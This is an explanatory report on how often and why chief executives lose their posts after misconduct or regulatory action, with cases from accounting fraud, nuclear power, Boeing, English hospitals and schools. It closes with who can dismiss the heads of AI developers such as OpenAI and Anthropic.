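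The averages combine mistakes and fraud, but chief executives lose their jobs at very different rates in the two cases. *Explaining CEO Retention in Misreporting Firms* (Beneish, Marshall and Yang, 2016) collects earlier estimates of these rates and adds a new one for 427 chief executives whose companies deliberately misreported. The table shows four of the rates.

| Chief executives | Share who lost the post |
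|---|---|
| Company corrected an innocuous error | 8% |
| Company deliberately misreported (the 427) | 43% |
| Company corrected an accounting irregularity | 49% |
| SEC named the chief executive in court filings | 88% |

The two middle rates describe similar cases in different samples. The first and third come from the same study, by Hennes, Leone and Miller, so differences in method cannot easily explain the gap between them. Boards seem to distinguish between a company that made an error and one that lied, at least when the difference is fairly clear.

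### When the regulator names those responsible

*The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) reports the highest rates of job loss. It traced all 2,206 people whom the SEC and the Justice Department held responsible for misreporting in 788 enforcement actions between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93 percent had lost their jobs, most through explicit dismissal. About 28 percent faced criminal charges and penalties, including jail sentences that averaged 4.3 years.

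The 93 percent figure has no matched comparison group, and enforcement takes 57 months on average. If 15 percent of executives left each year for ordinary reasons, an assumed rate, 54 percent would be gone within that time without any scandal (1 − 0.85^4.75). Ordinary departures probably account for some of the 93 percent, but the many explicit dismissals make it unlikely that they account for most of it.

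The figure also does not show that the regulator removed these people. They were more likely to lose their jobs if the misconduct had cost shareholders more and if the company was better governed. Because an SEC ban binds well-run and badly run companies alike, this pattern fits better with directors making the decision once an investigation has identified a culprit than with the SEC simply ordering people out. Similarly, poor bank ratings were associated with departures only where boards were more independent.

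Karpoff, Lee and Martin also describe how easily a study can wrongly credit a regulator with an executive's departure. A Japanese subsidiary of Boston Scientific, a medical device maker, had overstated its results. The company corrected them and cooperated with the SEC, which punished nobody but issued a public release to put the company on notice. The founder, Peter Nicholas, stepped down as chief executive about four months after the restatement. A researcher who counted every departure near a release would include his, although Karpoff, Lee and Martin found no evidence of a connection. In *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* (2014), Karpoff, Koester and colleagues later used 1,099 SEC cases to examine biases in four databases commonly used in such studies.

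Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal (2018), in *Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?*, studied serious cases from 2003 to 2015 and found that only 39 percent of the people involved lost their jobs, which seems to contradict the 93 percent found in earlier cases. They cite a widespread belief that enforcement became laxer after 2003.

But the two studies cover different people. Of the 499 in the newer one, only 37 come from SEC enforcement. Another 253 were defendants in shareholder lawsuits, many of which courts dismissed, and 209 were chief executives and finance chiefs of companies whose shares fell sharply after a restatement. The researchers assumed this last group was responsible because the law makes those two officers answerable for the accounts. They left out people under Justice Department investigation and counted only departures from one year before the discovery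 to two years after it. The overall figure of 39 percent is therefore mostly a rate for people whom no regulator had named. Even if all 37 people in the SEC cases lost their jobs, 34 percent of the others must have lost theirs to produce that figure.

Amiram and colleagues also estimate that about 26 percent made a net financial gain even after discovery, mainly because they kept their jobs and owned few shares. The estimated figure was roughly 5 percent among those who lost their jobs and about 39 percent among those who stayed. Dismissal therefore seems to account for much of what misreporting costs the person who does it.

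Someone deciding whether to misreport would also consider the chance of getting away with it. Misreporting has a positive expected payoff if the gain is larger than the loss on discovery multiplied by the chance of discovery. If that chance was 25 percent, as earlier research estimated, the expected payoff would have been positive for more than half of the people in the study. These calculations require many assumptions about pay and share prices, and they leave out disgrace.

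### Why finance chiefs go and founders stay

Finance chiefs often deserve blame for bad accounts. The Foster School of Business' *Who Cooks the Books?* reports that the SEC names finance chiefs as culpable in its enforcement releases more often than anyone else. But the finance chiefs of companies that manipulated their accounts had no more to gain from a higher share price than finance chiefs elsewhere. The chief executives of those companies had more to gain than other chief executives, and more power over their companies.

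These companies had also lost more finance chiefs than other companies in the three years before the manipulation began. The researchers suggest that some of those finance chiefs may have lost their jobs for refusing to take part. If so, frequent changes of finance chief may be a warning sign, and the one who leaves after an adverse finding may be a recent appointee who was fairly easy to pressure.

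Founders are especially hard to remove. Leone and Liu (2010) compared 96 newly public companies that disclosed accounting irregularities with similar companies that did not. At the companies with irregularities, 49 percent of non-founder chief executives left, compared with 29 percent of founders. Going Concern, an accounting news site, reports that in the same study finance chiefs kept their jobs about 18 percent of the time when a founder stayed as chief executive, and about 46 percent of the time when a non-founder did. Almost a quarter of finance chiefs stayed when a non-founder chief executive left, so they were at greater risk under a founder who stayed than under a non-founder who left. The rates for these smaller groups are rough because the study had only 96 companies with irregularities.

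Leone and Liu think that boards need to dismiss someone after an irregularity, and choose the finance chief because a founder is too hard to replace. A founder may know things about the business that a successor could not learn quickly. But founders also tend to own a lot of shares and may have chosen the directors, so boards may keep them because of their power over the board. Both explanations predict that founders keep their jobs, so the difference in survival alone cannot show which is right.

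Super Micro Computer, a server maker, followed the same pattern in 2024. Its auditor, Ernst & Young, resigned in October, saying it could no longer rely on what the company's managers and audit committee told it. The shares fell about a third in a day. A special committee reported in December that it had found no misconduct by managers, but recommended appointing a new finance chief. Charles Liang, the founder, remained chief executive.

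For chief executives in general, Beneish and colleagues treat the board's choice as a trade-off. Keeping one who misreported brings more lawsuits and higher audit bills, and gives up a chance to restore trust, while dismissing one means finding somebody at least as capable. Consistent with this, boards were an estimated 17 percent more likely to dismiss chief executives whose companies had done badly before the misreporting, and about 15 percent more likely to do so when another executive on the board was ready to take over.

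Boards were about 15 percent more likely to keep the chief executive when outside directors and the chief executive had both sold unusually large amounts of stock while the accounts were wrong. Beneish and colleagues infer that the directors trusted the chief executive and shared inside knowledge. The directors might equally have feared that a dismissed executive would talk and raise questions about their own profits.

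Beneish and colleagues found that some founders' resignations looked cosmetic, because the founders stayed on as chairman or in another leading post.

### Do controls improve?

Li and colleagues studied controls, and come closer to a direct comparison than Palvia's study of bank profits did. They found that companies with a new finance chief were no more likely to get a better section 404 opinion afterwards, unless the new chief was better qualified than the predecessor. Boards that dismiss a finance chief mainly to satisfy investors may therefore see little improvement in controls.

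This is still an association. A company that can attract a highly qualified finance chief can usually also pay for new software and more accountants, which might have fixed the controls under the previous chief. *The impact of Sarbanes-Oxley on internal control remediation* found that companies with more resources, including larger and more profitable ones, were more likely to have repaired their 2004 weaknesses by 2005. The new chief's qualifications may also reflect how seriously the board took the problem.

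Other research looks beyond the finance chief, including *Changes in Corporate Governance Associated with the Revelation of Internal Control Material Weaknesses* (Johnstone, Li and Rupley, 2011). In *Audit Committees, Boards of Directors, and Remediation of Material Weaknesses*, Goh (2009) studied companies that disclosed weaknesses between July 2003 and December 2004. Companies whose audit committees were larger and had more financial expertise fixed the weaknesses sooner. In *Corporate governance attributes and remediation of internal control material weaknesses*, Mitra and Hossain (2011) followed 528 companies with adverse opinions from 2004 to 2006 and linked remediation to diligent boards that were independent of the chief executive. Such boards may also be more willing to replace managers, so researchers who look only at the new manager could credit that person with the directors' work.

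Replacing a chief executive may even do harm for a while. Beidi Li (2012), in *CEO turnover and internal control material weaknesses*, argues that the change disrupts an organisation and may weaken its controls. People who know why a control exists may leave with their boss, and the successor has to rebuild the team while also responding to the auditor.

New managers do not always end misconduct. Of the 1,433 executives whose careers Karpoff, Lee and Martin could follow, 402 (28 percent) had joined the company after the misreporting began, but regulators still held them responsible for it. Some of them had presumably inherited false accounts and found it easier to continue the misreporting than to confess.

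### Who dismisses the auditor?

A better audit opinion does not prove that controls have improved, because the company may have changed its auditor. Ettredge, Heintz and colleagues (2011), in *Auditor Realignments Accompanying Implementation of SOX 404 ICFR Reporting Requirements*, found that companies with adverse opinions on their controls were more likely to dismiss their auditors afterwards. Some may have wanted a more lenient auditor, while others may have wanted one that would have caught the problem sooner. To tell whether controls improved or the new auditor was more lenient, researchers would have to compare companies that kept the same auditor with those that switched, and check whether their accounts later needed correcting.

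In *Associations between SOX 404 opinions and auditors, audit committees, and executives*, a study of 2,454 companies outside finance, Yan found that auditor resignations were also associated with adverse opinions, both before and after the opinion. An auditor may decide that a badly controlled client is not worth the risk of a lawsuit. Resigning protects the auditor, but the company loses the outsider who knows most about the problem, and the successor has to start again.

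Shareholders may blame an auditor for issuing an adverse opinion. *Adverse Section 404 Opinions and Shareholder Dissatisfaction toward Auditors* (2009) compared 240 companies that received adverse opinions with 240 matched companies that did not. Shareholders might think the auditor too strict, or wonder why it had not dealt with the weakness earlier. Their dissatisfaction depended partly on whether the company had also recently restated its accounts. An auditor that finds an old error may also reveal that it missed the error in an earlier audit.

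Lawmakers have tried three main remedies. Sarbanes-Oxley moved the choice of auditor from managers to the audit committee. This helps most when the chief executive is the problem and the directors are independent. It helps much less when a controlling shareholder chooses the directors, or when the directors have their own reasons to conceal past problems.

Mandatory auditor rotation limits how much an auditor can lose by being frank, because one that must leave next year has only one year of profit from the client at stake. American law requires the partners who lead and review an audit to step aside after five years but lets the firm stay, so the firm still has an interest in keeping the client. The European Union generally requires listed companies to change firms after ten years, though member states can allow longer. However, a new auditor knows less about the business and may miss things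 in its first years.

Public inspection makes it riskier for auditors to be lenient. Sarbanes-Oxley created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms every year if they have more than 100 listed clients and at least every three years if they have fewer. An auditor that overlooks a weakness to please one client may damage its reputation with all its clients. However, the board doesn't name the clients when it publishes the faults it finds in particular audits, and it keeps criticism of a firm's own quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

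The effects of each remedy in the United States are hard to separate, because the same act introduced section 404, new powers for audit committees, the five-year limit for partners and public inspection. Together they may have made little difference to who loses a job. According to the University of Arkansas' *Chief Financial Officers of Earnings-Restatement Firms Experience Higher Turnover, Study Finds*, finance chiefs of restating companies left more often than those of similar companies, but there was little evidence that the act had changed the rate.

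## What has happened in nuclear power, aviation, hospitals and schools?

Safety regulators can stop a reactor or an aircraft from operating, but they do not choose the heads of power companies or aircraft makers. Chief executives left Philadelphia Electric and Boeing while such restrictions were costing the companies heavily. The state can replace the leaders of English hospitals and schools more directly, because it usually both owns these institutions and judges their performance. Schools that narrowly fail an inspection improve afterwards, though nobody has shown that a new head is the reason. In the most direct study of English hospitals, chief executives made little difference to results.

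### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

Two outside bodies assessed Peach Bottom, a nuclear power station that Philadelphia Electric ran in Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors and can shut them down. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a private body that the power companies founded in December 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. It inspects every plant and grades it from 1 (best) to 5, but does not publish the grades. INPO has described its board as 12 chief executives and two presidents of member companies, so its inspectors ultimately answer to executives of the companies they inspect.

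Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* that the nuclear industry's grading of its own plants, through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), worked surprisingly well, because an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Each company therefore has a reason to press the worst performer to improve. INPO's president reads the grades to the chief executives in a closed meeting, and the industry's own insurer charges more for plants with poor grades.

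Zack Pate, INPO's president, described its dealings with Philadelphia Electric in a letter of 11 January 1988 to the head of a committee of the company's directors. The company's president, Austin, then forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988). According to Pate, inspectors found declining performance in December 1984 and told Austin and the chief executive, Lee Everett, that they were worried about standards and accountability. A year later they gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to Everett that standards were "unacceptably low", and later complained that managers had been defensive when they heard the results. The plant received a 4 at the next inspection and another 5 at the one after that.

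The NRC was also worried. According to the agency's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), an NRC inspector saw an operator apparently asleep on duty in June 1985. A year later the agency criticised managers for not dealing with the causes of the plant's problems, and in November 1986 its chairman met Everett privately. Two senior executives responsible for the plant retired at the end of that year, but Everett and Austin kept their posts.

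Insiders exposed the worst problems. The company had hired six engineers from General Electric to make the operators more professional. The engineers saw operators sleeping on shift and told managers, and when that achieved nothing, they went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the company to shut down the plant until the agency had approved a detailed plan for running it safely. The company's own interviews, which Pate's staff saw only in December, included an account of a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

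The order required a plan rather than a resignation, but ignoring it would have been very expensive. The shutdown cost the company $58 million in 1987. In filings before the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1987), objectors argued that customers should not pay for the electricity the company had to buy elsewhere, so shareholders might have had to pay for it.

The company's first plan, in August 1987, mostly blamed people at the plant. In September the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, rebuked its executives in what a spokesman called "the strongest tongue-lashing I've ever heard him give", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). In October the NRC stopped reviewing the plan, largely because it did not deal with the company's failure to find and fix its own problems. A revised plan in November conceded that corporate management had not recognised how serious the problems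 were. To reopen the plant, Everett and Austin now had to tell the NRC that their own level of the company had failed.

Pate had told the directors in August 1987 that the company's basic approach to running nuclear plants had not changed and that improvements were unlikely to last. In a blunter letter in January, he wrote that the company had removed or disciplined the plant manager, shift supervisors and operators, but apparently nobody at headquarters. He dismissed a recent reorganisation because mostly the same managers held the key posts, and he thought hiring a single outsider would not be enough. He told the directors that "accountability should be exercised", but did not name anyone for dismissal.

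Philadelphia Electric made the plausible argument that the trouble lay at Peach Bottom, since its other nuclear plant, Limerick, was doing well under the same executives. Pate replied that Limerick's performance was about average for a new plant, perhaps slightly better, and that companies with older reactors tend to staff new ones with proven people. Two plants are too few to settle the argument. But inspectors had reported many of the same faults at Peach Bottom every year from 1984 to 1987, and even if the faults began at the plant, headquarters was responsible for getting them corrected.

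Pate also sent copies of the letter for every director, and asked the company to show it to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. The letter's contents soon reached the press. Austin resigned on 3 February, 23 days after the letter's date, according to a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group. But according to the NRC, he retired in March. On 7 March the company announced a new president, Joseph Paquette, and said that Everett would retire after the annual meeting in April, according to the NRC's *Preliminary Notification of Event or Unusual Occurrence* (1988). Paquette would then succeed him as chairman and chief executive. Corbin McNeill, an executive on loan from another power company, took charge of the nuclear plants. Everett remained a director until he resigned from the board in October, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported.

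Pate's letter probably determined when Everett and Austin left. They had kept their jobs through two of INPO's lowest grades, private warnings from the NRC and nine months of shutdown, but within two months of the letter they had left or were leaving. The official records call the departures retirements, and both men may have been planning to leave soon anyway. But a board that was just waiting for them to retire would have had little reason to replace both during a crisis.

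INPO probably could not have done this alone. It had first given Peach Bottom its lowest grade two years earlier, without result. The main difference in 1988 was that the NRC had closed the plant and would not let it reopen. The NRC's order made delay expensive, and INPO told the directors in its letter that the cause of the plant's problems was at headquarters. Without that letter, the directors might have kept accepting the executives' view that the trouble was confined to the plant.

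### Did Peach Bottom run better afterwards?

In April 1989 the NRC voted 3 to 0 to let the plant restart. By then the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The NRC's fine, a record at the time, was $1.25 million, or 0.5% of that. The NRC's power to keep a plant closed therefore threatens a company in this position far more than its power to fine.

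The NRC's *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance* for August 1988 to June 1989 credits the changes among corporate and plant managers with improving performance. But compared with the previous period, ratings improved in only two of the seven areas (emergency preparedness and security), while engineering got worse and the other four stayed the same. This comparison misses most of the change, because the previous period began after the shutdown and included several months under the new leaders.

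The improvement lasted. In July 1997, the NRC gave Peach Bottom its top rating for operations, maintenance and plant support and its second-best for engineering, as it had in the previous assessment (NRC 1997). Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the plant had shown the same faults four years in a row. But American nuclear plants generally became safer and more reliable over this period, so Peach Bottom would probably have improved somewhat under any leaders.

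It is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to Paquette and McNeill, because so much else changed. By the end of January 1988, before either of them took over, the company had hired 29 outsiders for its nuclear organisation, 12 of them managers or supervisors, and had put a veteran of the Navy's nuclear programme in charge of the site. It also retrained the operators, rewrote procedures and repaired equipment. NRC inspectors spent 8,154 hours on the plant in the eleven months of the assessment, and that scrutiny probably kept managers attentive too.

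The operators' record is some evidence that management mattered. Of the 39 operators who worked in the control room at restart, 24 had been there when the NRC closed the plant. In 1989 the NRC found that the operators followed procedures closely, though one shift crew had first failed a simulator test. Most of them were the same people, so bad hiring alone cannot explain the old behaviour. Retraining, constant inspection and the less comfortable chairs that the company bought to discourage napping might also explain the improvement.

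### Boeing, 2019 and 2024

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves American aircraft designs and can ground aircraft or limit how many a manufacturer builds, but it does not choose manufacturers' chief executives. Two Boeing chief executives left after failures of the company's 737 MAX airliner. In both cases, the regulator, the airlines and investors were all putting pressure on the company at the same time.

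Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a flight-control system repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single sensor gave a faulty reading. The FAA had approved the design in 2017 and let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash. It grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after China and the European Union had done so.

Dennis Muilenburg, chief executive since 2015, stayed for another nine months. In October the board replaced him as chairman, and later that month he faced two hostile hearings in Congress. He kept predicting that the MAX would be flying again by the end of the year, and Boeing kept building aircraft it could not deliver. On 12 December the head of the FAA, Steve Dickson, met Muilenburg and told him this schedule was unrealistic. Dickson was also concerned that Boeing's public statements looked like an attempt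 to hurry the agency. Four days later Boeing announced that it would suspend production. On 23 December the board removed Muilenburg, saying it needed to restore confidence and repair relations with regulators and customers.

The dismissal, eleven days after Dickson's meeting, resembles what happened at Barclays in 2012, when the governor of the Bank of England told directors that regulators had lost confidence in the chief executive. But Dickson spoke directly to Muilenburg, and there is no public evidence that he asked anyone for a resignation. He refused to be rushed, so Muilenburg's forecasts became broken promises to the airlines, which had cancelled thousands of flights, and to investors, who were paying for aircraft that sat in car parks.

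The crisis began with the two 737 MAX crashes, not with action by the FAA. Without the second crash, the aircraft would probably have stayed in service and Dennis Muilenburg would probably have remained Boeing's chief executive. But once the MAX was grounded, only the regulators could let it fly again, and the board needed their trust to restore Boeing's main source of income.

Dave Calhoun, who replaced Muilenburg, had been a Boeing director since 2009. The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020. On 5 January 2024, four years into Calhoun's tenure, a panel blew out of a new MAX on an Alaska Airlines flight. Nobody died, but investigators found that the aircraft had left the factory without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. In 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, blamed Boeing's training and supervision of its factory workers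 and criticised the FAA's oversight. Changing the chief executive in 2019 had evidently not fixed how Boeing built aircraft.

Within three weeks of the blowout the FAA barred Boeing from increasing production of the MAX, much as the Federal Reserve had stopped Wells Fargo from growing. In late February the FAA gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan to improve quality. On 25 March Calhoun announced that he would leave by the end of the year. The chairman decided not to seek re-election, and the head of the airliner division left at once.

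The airlines played a more visible part in this departure than the regulator did. Days before Calhoun's announcement, the press reported that the heads of several large American airlines had asked to meet Boeing's directors without him. Calhoun called the decision his own, and at 66 he might have retired soon anyway. The two pressures were connected, because the production limit meant that airlines would wait longer for aircraft. When a regulator restricts a company's output, the company's customers have a reason to complain to the board, and they can say things about the chief executive that a regulator might not.

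Kelly Ortberg, an outsider, took over as Boeing's chief executive in August 2024. In October 2025 the FAA let Boeing raise production from 38 aircraft a month to 42, after reviewing its production lines. That is a sign of progress, but Boeing was carrying out the quality plan that the FAA had demanded before Ortberg arrived, so it is unclear how much of the progress is due to him.

### English hospitals in special measures

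The state owns most English hospitals through the National Health Service (NHS), which it funds. Organisations called trusts, each with its own board and chief executive, run the hospitals. A state regulator, the Care Quality Commission, inspects the trusts, and from 2013 to 2021 national bodies could put a failing trust into "special measures" and have its leaders replaced.

A hospital trust has no founder or controlling shareholder to protect its chief executive, so forcing the chief executive out is much easier than at a company. But the state also sets hospitals' budgets and many of their targets. If a hospital fails because it has too little money or too few nurses, the officials who judge its chief executive may share the blame, and a dismissal can draw attention away from their role.

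In July 2013 the government put 11 NHS trusts into special measures after a review of 14 with high death rates. Regulators gave each trust an improvement director and usually a stronger hospital as a partner, and assessed whether its leaders were capable of doing their jobs. Many leaders left over the following years. In *Leadership in today's NHS* (2018), the King's Fund, a health think tank, found that 14 percent of executive posts were vacant at trusts with the worst rating, compared with 3 percent at those with the best. Forced departures could explain this gap, but so could a shortage of candidates willing to run a failing hospital.

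When a hospital trust recovers under a fairly new chief executive, special measures did not necessarily cause the change of leader. Keith McNeil resigned as head of Cambridge University Hospitals in September 2015, shortly before inspectors rated the trust "inadequate" and it entered special measures. Under his successor, Roland Sinker, the trust left special measures in January 2017, rated "good". Clare Panniker took over at Basildon and Thurrock in 2012, the year before special measures began there. Regulators kept her, and in June 2014 the trust became the first to leave special measures, also rated "good". A simple count of such recoveries would include both trusts, although special measures cannot have led to Panniker's appointment.

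Both trusts also had outside help, and both started from such a low point that some recovery was likely. Crediting the new leaders would require knowing how similar hospitals did with the same help but without a change of chief executive.

*The Role of Top Managers in the Public Sector*, by Janke, Propper and Sadun, examines the broader question of how much top managers affect a hospital. It follows chief executives who ran more than one hospital. If a chief executive makes a difference, results should change in a similar way at each hospital when that person arrives. The results measured ranged from the resources hospitals used to how their patients fared.

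They found little evidence that top managers affected hospitals' performance. Pay still differed between individual managers, which suggests boards believed some were better than others. *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector*, an earlier version that looked only at chief executives, says the results cast doubt on changing leaders as a way to improve performance.

One possible reason is size. The researchers note in an article for VoxEU that the average NHS hospital organisation has 4,500 employees, and that giving managers more freedom has helped in smaller public bodies such as schools. A chief executive who stays for only a few years may also leave before any changes take effect. National rules and targets may leave chief executives little to decide. If so, the finding would apply less to a private company whose chief executive can close a division or cancel a product.

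The study also covers ordinary changes of leadership, most of which did not involve a regulator. Moving competent managers between hospitals could make no difference on average even if removing an exceptionally bad one would help a great deal. But a regulator that relies on this exception has to be able to identify the exceptionally bad managers, and cannot assume that everyone in charge of a failing hospital is one.

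### Schools that fail an inspection

Ofsted inspects English schools and publishes its judgements. A failed inspection does not automatically lead to the head teacher's dismissal, but the school's governors or the local authority may dismiss the head. From 2016 the government had to turn any council-run school that Ofsted rated "inadequate" into an academy, a state school run by an independent trust, and the trust often brought in its own head. In *Keeping Your Head* (2017), the National Foundation for Educational Research found that heads were more likely to leave schools with poor Ofsted ratings, though some of them would have left anyway.

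The threat can do serious harm even if nobody carries it out. In December 2023 a coroner found that an Ofsted inspection had contributed to the suicide of Ruth Perry. The inspectors had downgraded her primary school from the top rating to the bottom one. In 2024 Ofsted stopped giving state schools a single overall grade.

Failing schools tend to do better the following year whatever anyone does, because of regression to the mean. Allen and Burgess deal with this in *How should we treat under-performing schools?* by comparing schools that only just failed their Ofsted inspections with schools that only just passed. They identified these schools using the grades Ofsted gave on many separate criteria as well as overall. Schools just either side of the line should be much alike, and equally likely to have had a bad year, so any later difference between them probably comes from failing the inspection.

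The grades on the separate criteria predict whether a school fails, but not perfectly. Statisticians call this a "fuzzy" design, and it needs one extra step:

effect of failing = jump in later results at the line / jump in the chance of failing at the line

Suppose, with invented numbers, that crossing the line raises the chance of failing by 50 percentage points, and that average results are 0.05 standard deviations higher on the failing side. Only half of the schools that crossed the line failed because of it, so the effect on those schools is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 standard deviations.

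Allen and Burgess also found an effect of about 0.1 standard deviations, according to the University of Bristol's summary. That would move a pupil from the middle of the national distribution to about the 54th percentile. Results improved in compulsory core subjects, so schools cannot have achieved the whole gain by steering pupils towards easier courses. Low-ability pupils gained little, while middle- and high-ability pupils gained about equally.

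Allen and Burgess attribute much of the gain to the "public shame" of failing, according to Tes' *Heads spring into action after 'failure'*. But failure also brought repeat inspections, a plan for improvement, sometimes outside help and sometimes a new head, and the comparison measures their combined effect. It applies only to schools near the line between passing and failing, whereas heads are probably most at risk of losing their jobs at schools that fail badly.

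When a school's test scores improve after it fails an inspection, at least part of the improvement probably comes from the people already there rather than a new head. According to an article from LSE, a failed school's scores might have recovered without the inspection, and teachers under pressure may resort to tricks to raise them. To address the first problem, the economist Iftikhar Hussain compared primary schools that failed early in the school year with schools that failed late in the year, after their pupils had taken the national tests. The early failures did better in the tests, and few of them could have hired a new head and benefited from the change in the months between the inspection and the tests.

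Some schools get poor ratings for years. The Nuffield Foundation's *Underperforming schools need more support to avoid downward spiral* argues that these "stuck" schools need more help, and that turning them into academies does not always fix them. Because parents avoid such schools and funding depends on the number of pupils, the schools lose money they need to improve, and a new head faces the same shortage.

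The United States came closer to testing new leaders on a large scale. Under the 2009 economic stimulus, the country's weakest public schools could receive up to $2 million a year for three years if they adopted one of four reform models. The two most common models required a school to replace its principal, unless the principal had been appointed recently. One of these, called "turnaround", also required replacing at least half the staff.

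*School Turnarounds* (Dee, 2012) compared Californian schools just above and just below the cutoffs for grant eligibility. The grants raised test results enough to close about a quarter of the gap between the weakest schools and the state's target. The gains appeared to be concentrated in schools that used the turnaround model. Both common models required a new principal, but turnaround also required replacing teachers, which suggests that a new principal was not enough without new teachers. However, schools chose their own model, and the more determined ones may have chosen turnaround.

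A later evaluation for the US Department of Education, by Dragoset and colleagues in 2017, used schools from many states. It found that the grants, which were worth as much as $6 million and usually came with a new principal, had on average no significant effect on test scores, graduation or college enrolment. California may have used the money better than most states, or Dee's first-year gains may have faded.

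## Who can dismiss the head of an AI developer today?

The board of each major AI developer can dismiss its chief executive, but somebody else can reverse the decision by replacing directors. At OpenAI, a charitable foundation has that power. At Anthropic, an independent trust chooses most of the directors, and the founders can apparently overrule the trust if enough employees support them. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX, which owns xAI, have enough votes to replace directors who oppose them.

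### OpenAI

OpenAI began as a charity and later set up a company to raise money from investors. In October 2025 it turned the company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns only 26 percent of the company. But according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the foundation appoints and removes all of the company's directors under a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general.

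Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, answers to the company's board. If the board refused to dismiss him, or dismissed him against the OpenAI Foundation's wishes, the foundation could appoint directors who would reverse the decision. Investors elect neither board, because the foundation appoints the company's directors and the foundation's own directors choose their successors.

In practice the foundation adds little as a second check. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. To overrule a decision to keep Altman, the directors who had just made it would have to meet again as the foundation and vote to replace themselves. Ellen Aprill, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, also worries that directors on both boards will find it hard to ignore the company's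 potential profits.

Two of the foundation's directors have no vote on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, serves only on the foundation's board, as Delaware's attorney general noted when she finished reviewing the restructuring. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as an observer.

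Kolter's committee can overrule Altman, the chief executive, on whether to release a model, but it cannot dismiss him. Normally Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after advice from an internal group. Under the agreement with California, the committee can demand changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

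A long halt to OpenAI's model releases could still put its chief executive's job at risk. The Federal Reserve never ordered Wells Fargo to replace Tim Sloan, but its cap on the bank's growth made it costly to keep him. OpenAI's safety committee could put similar pressure on the company by refusing to approve a model until specific management failings were fixed. Unlike the Federal Reserve, the committee belongs to a foundation that owns a quarter of the company, so a halt would also reduce the value of the foundation's assets.

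### Anthropic

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to its prospectus, the holders of two special shares divide control of the board, and neither share carries a right to profits.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the company's Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. In 2023, Anthropic described the trust as five people with no financial interest in the company, who would serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The company's board picked the first five. Existing trustees now choose new ones "in consultation with the company", as Anthropic put it when Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in 2026.

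*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that four of the five trustee seats are filled. Besides Bernanke, the trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist. They have run or advised large institutions, but none made a career in AI safety. If they doubted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on a technical question, they would probably need outside experts to judge whether the doubt was justified.

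The founders control the other special share, Class F, through a company called Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of every director the trust does not choose, and issuing more shares cannot dilute it. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it, so any four can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If there is no majority, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share lapses after the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

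The founders also own ordinary shares, which give each of them another 1.6 percent of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together they have about 61.3 percent (50.1 + 7 × 1.6). Amodei alone has far less power than Zuckerberg or Musk, because he needs three other founders to vote with him. One of the other founders is his sister Daniela, the company's president and chair of its board.

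### Could the trust dismiss Amodei?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot dismiss the company's chief executive directly. An Anthropic spokesperson said so in 2023, in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The prospectus gives the trust no wider powers, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The trustees would have to persuade the directors they elected to dismiss him, or replace them with directors who agreed to do so.

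That requires four votes on a board of seven. The trust fully controls only three of those seats, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. It nominates a fourth director but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which HeadTopics expects the founders to control. Stokel-Walker, by contrast, counts four directors as the trust's, which would be just enough.

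Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies in which one holder controls the election of directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. The trust's voting power therefore allowed the company to put Daniela Amodei on a committee that can block the trust.

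If the fourth director sided with the founders, the trust would have three votes and the dismissal would fail. It would also fail if Amodei had to abstain and the other six split evenly, since a tie is not a majority. An empty seat could have the same effect. In early October 2026, one of the trust's four seats had been vacant since May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Trustees who wanted the option of dismissing a chief executive would need to fill vacancies before a crisis.

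The directors might also refuse, because they owe duties to the company as a whole and are not the trustees' agents. The trust could remove the three directors it fully controls and try again, but by then the founders would know what it was planning.

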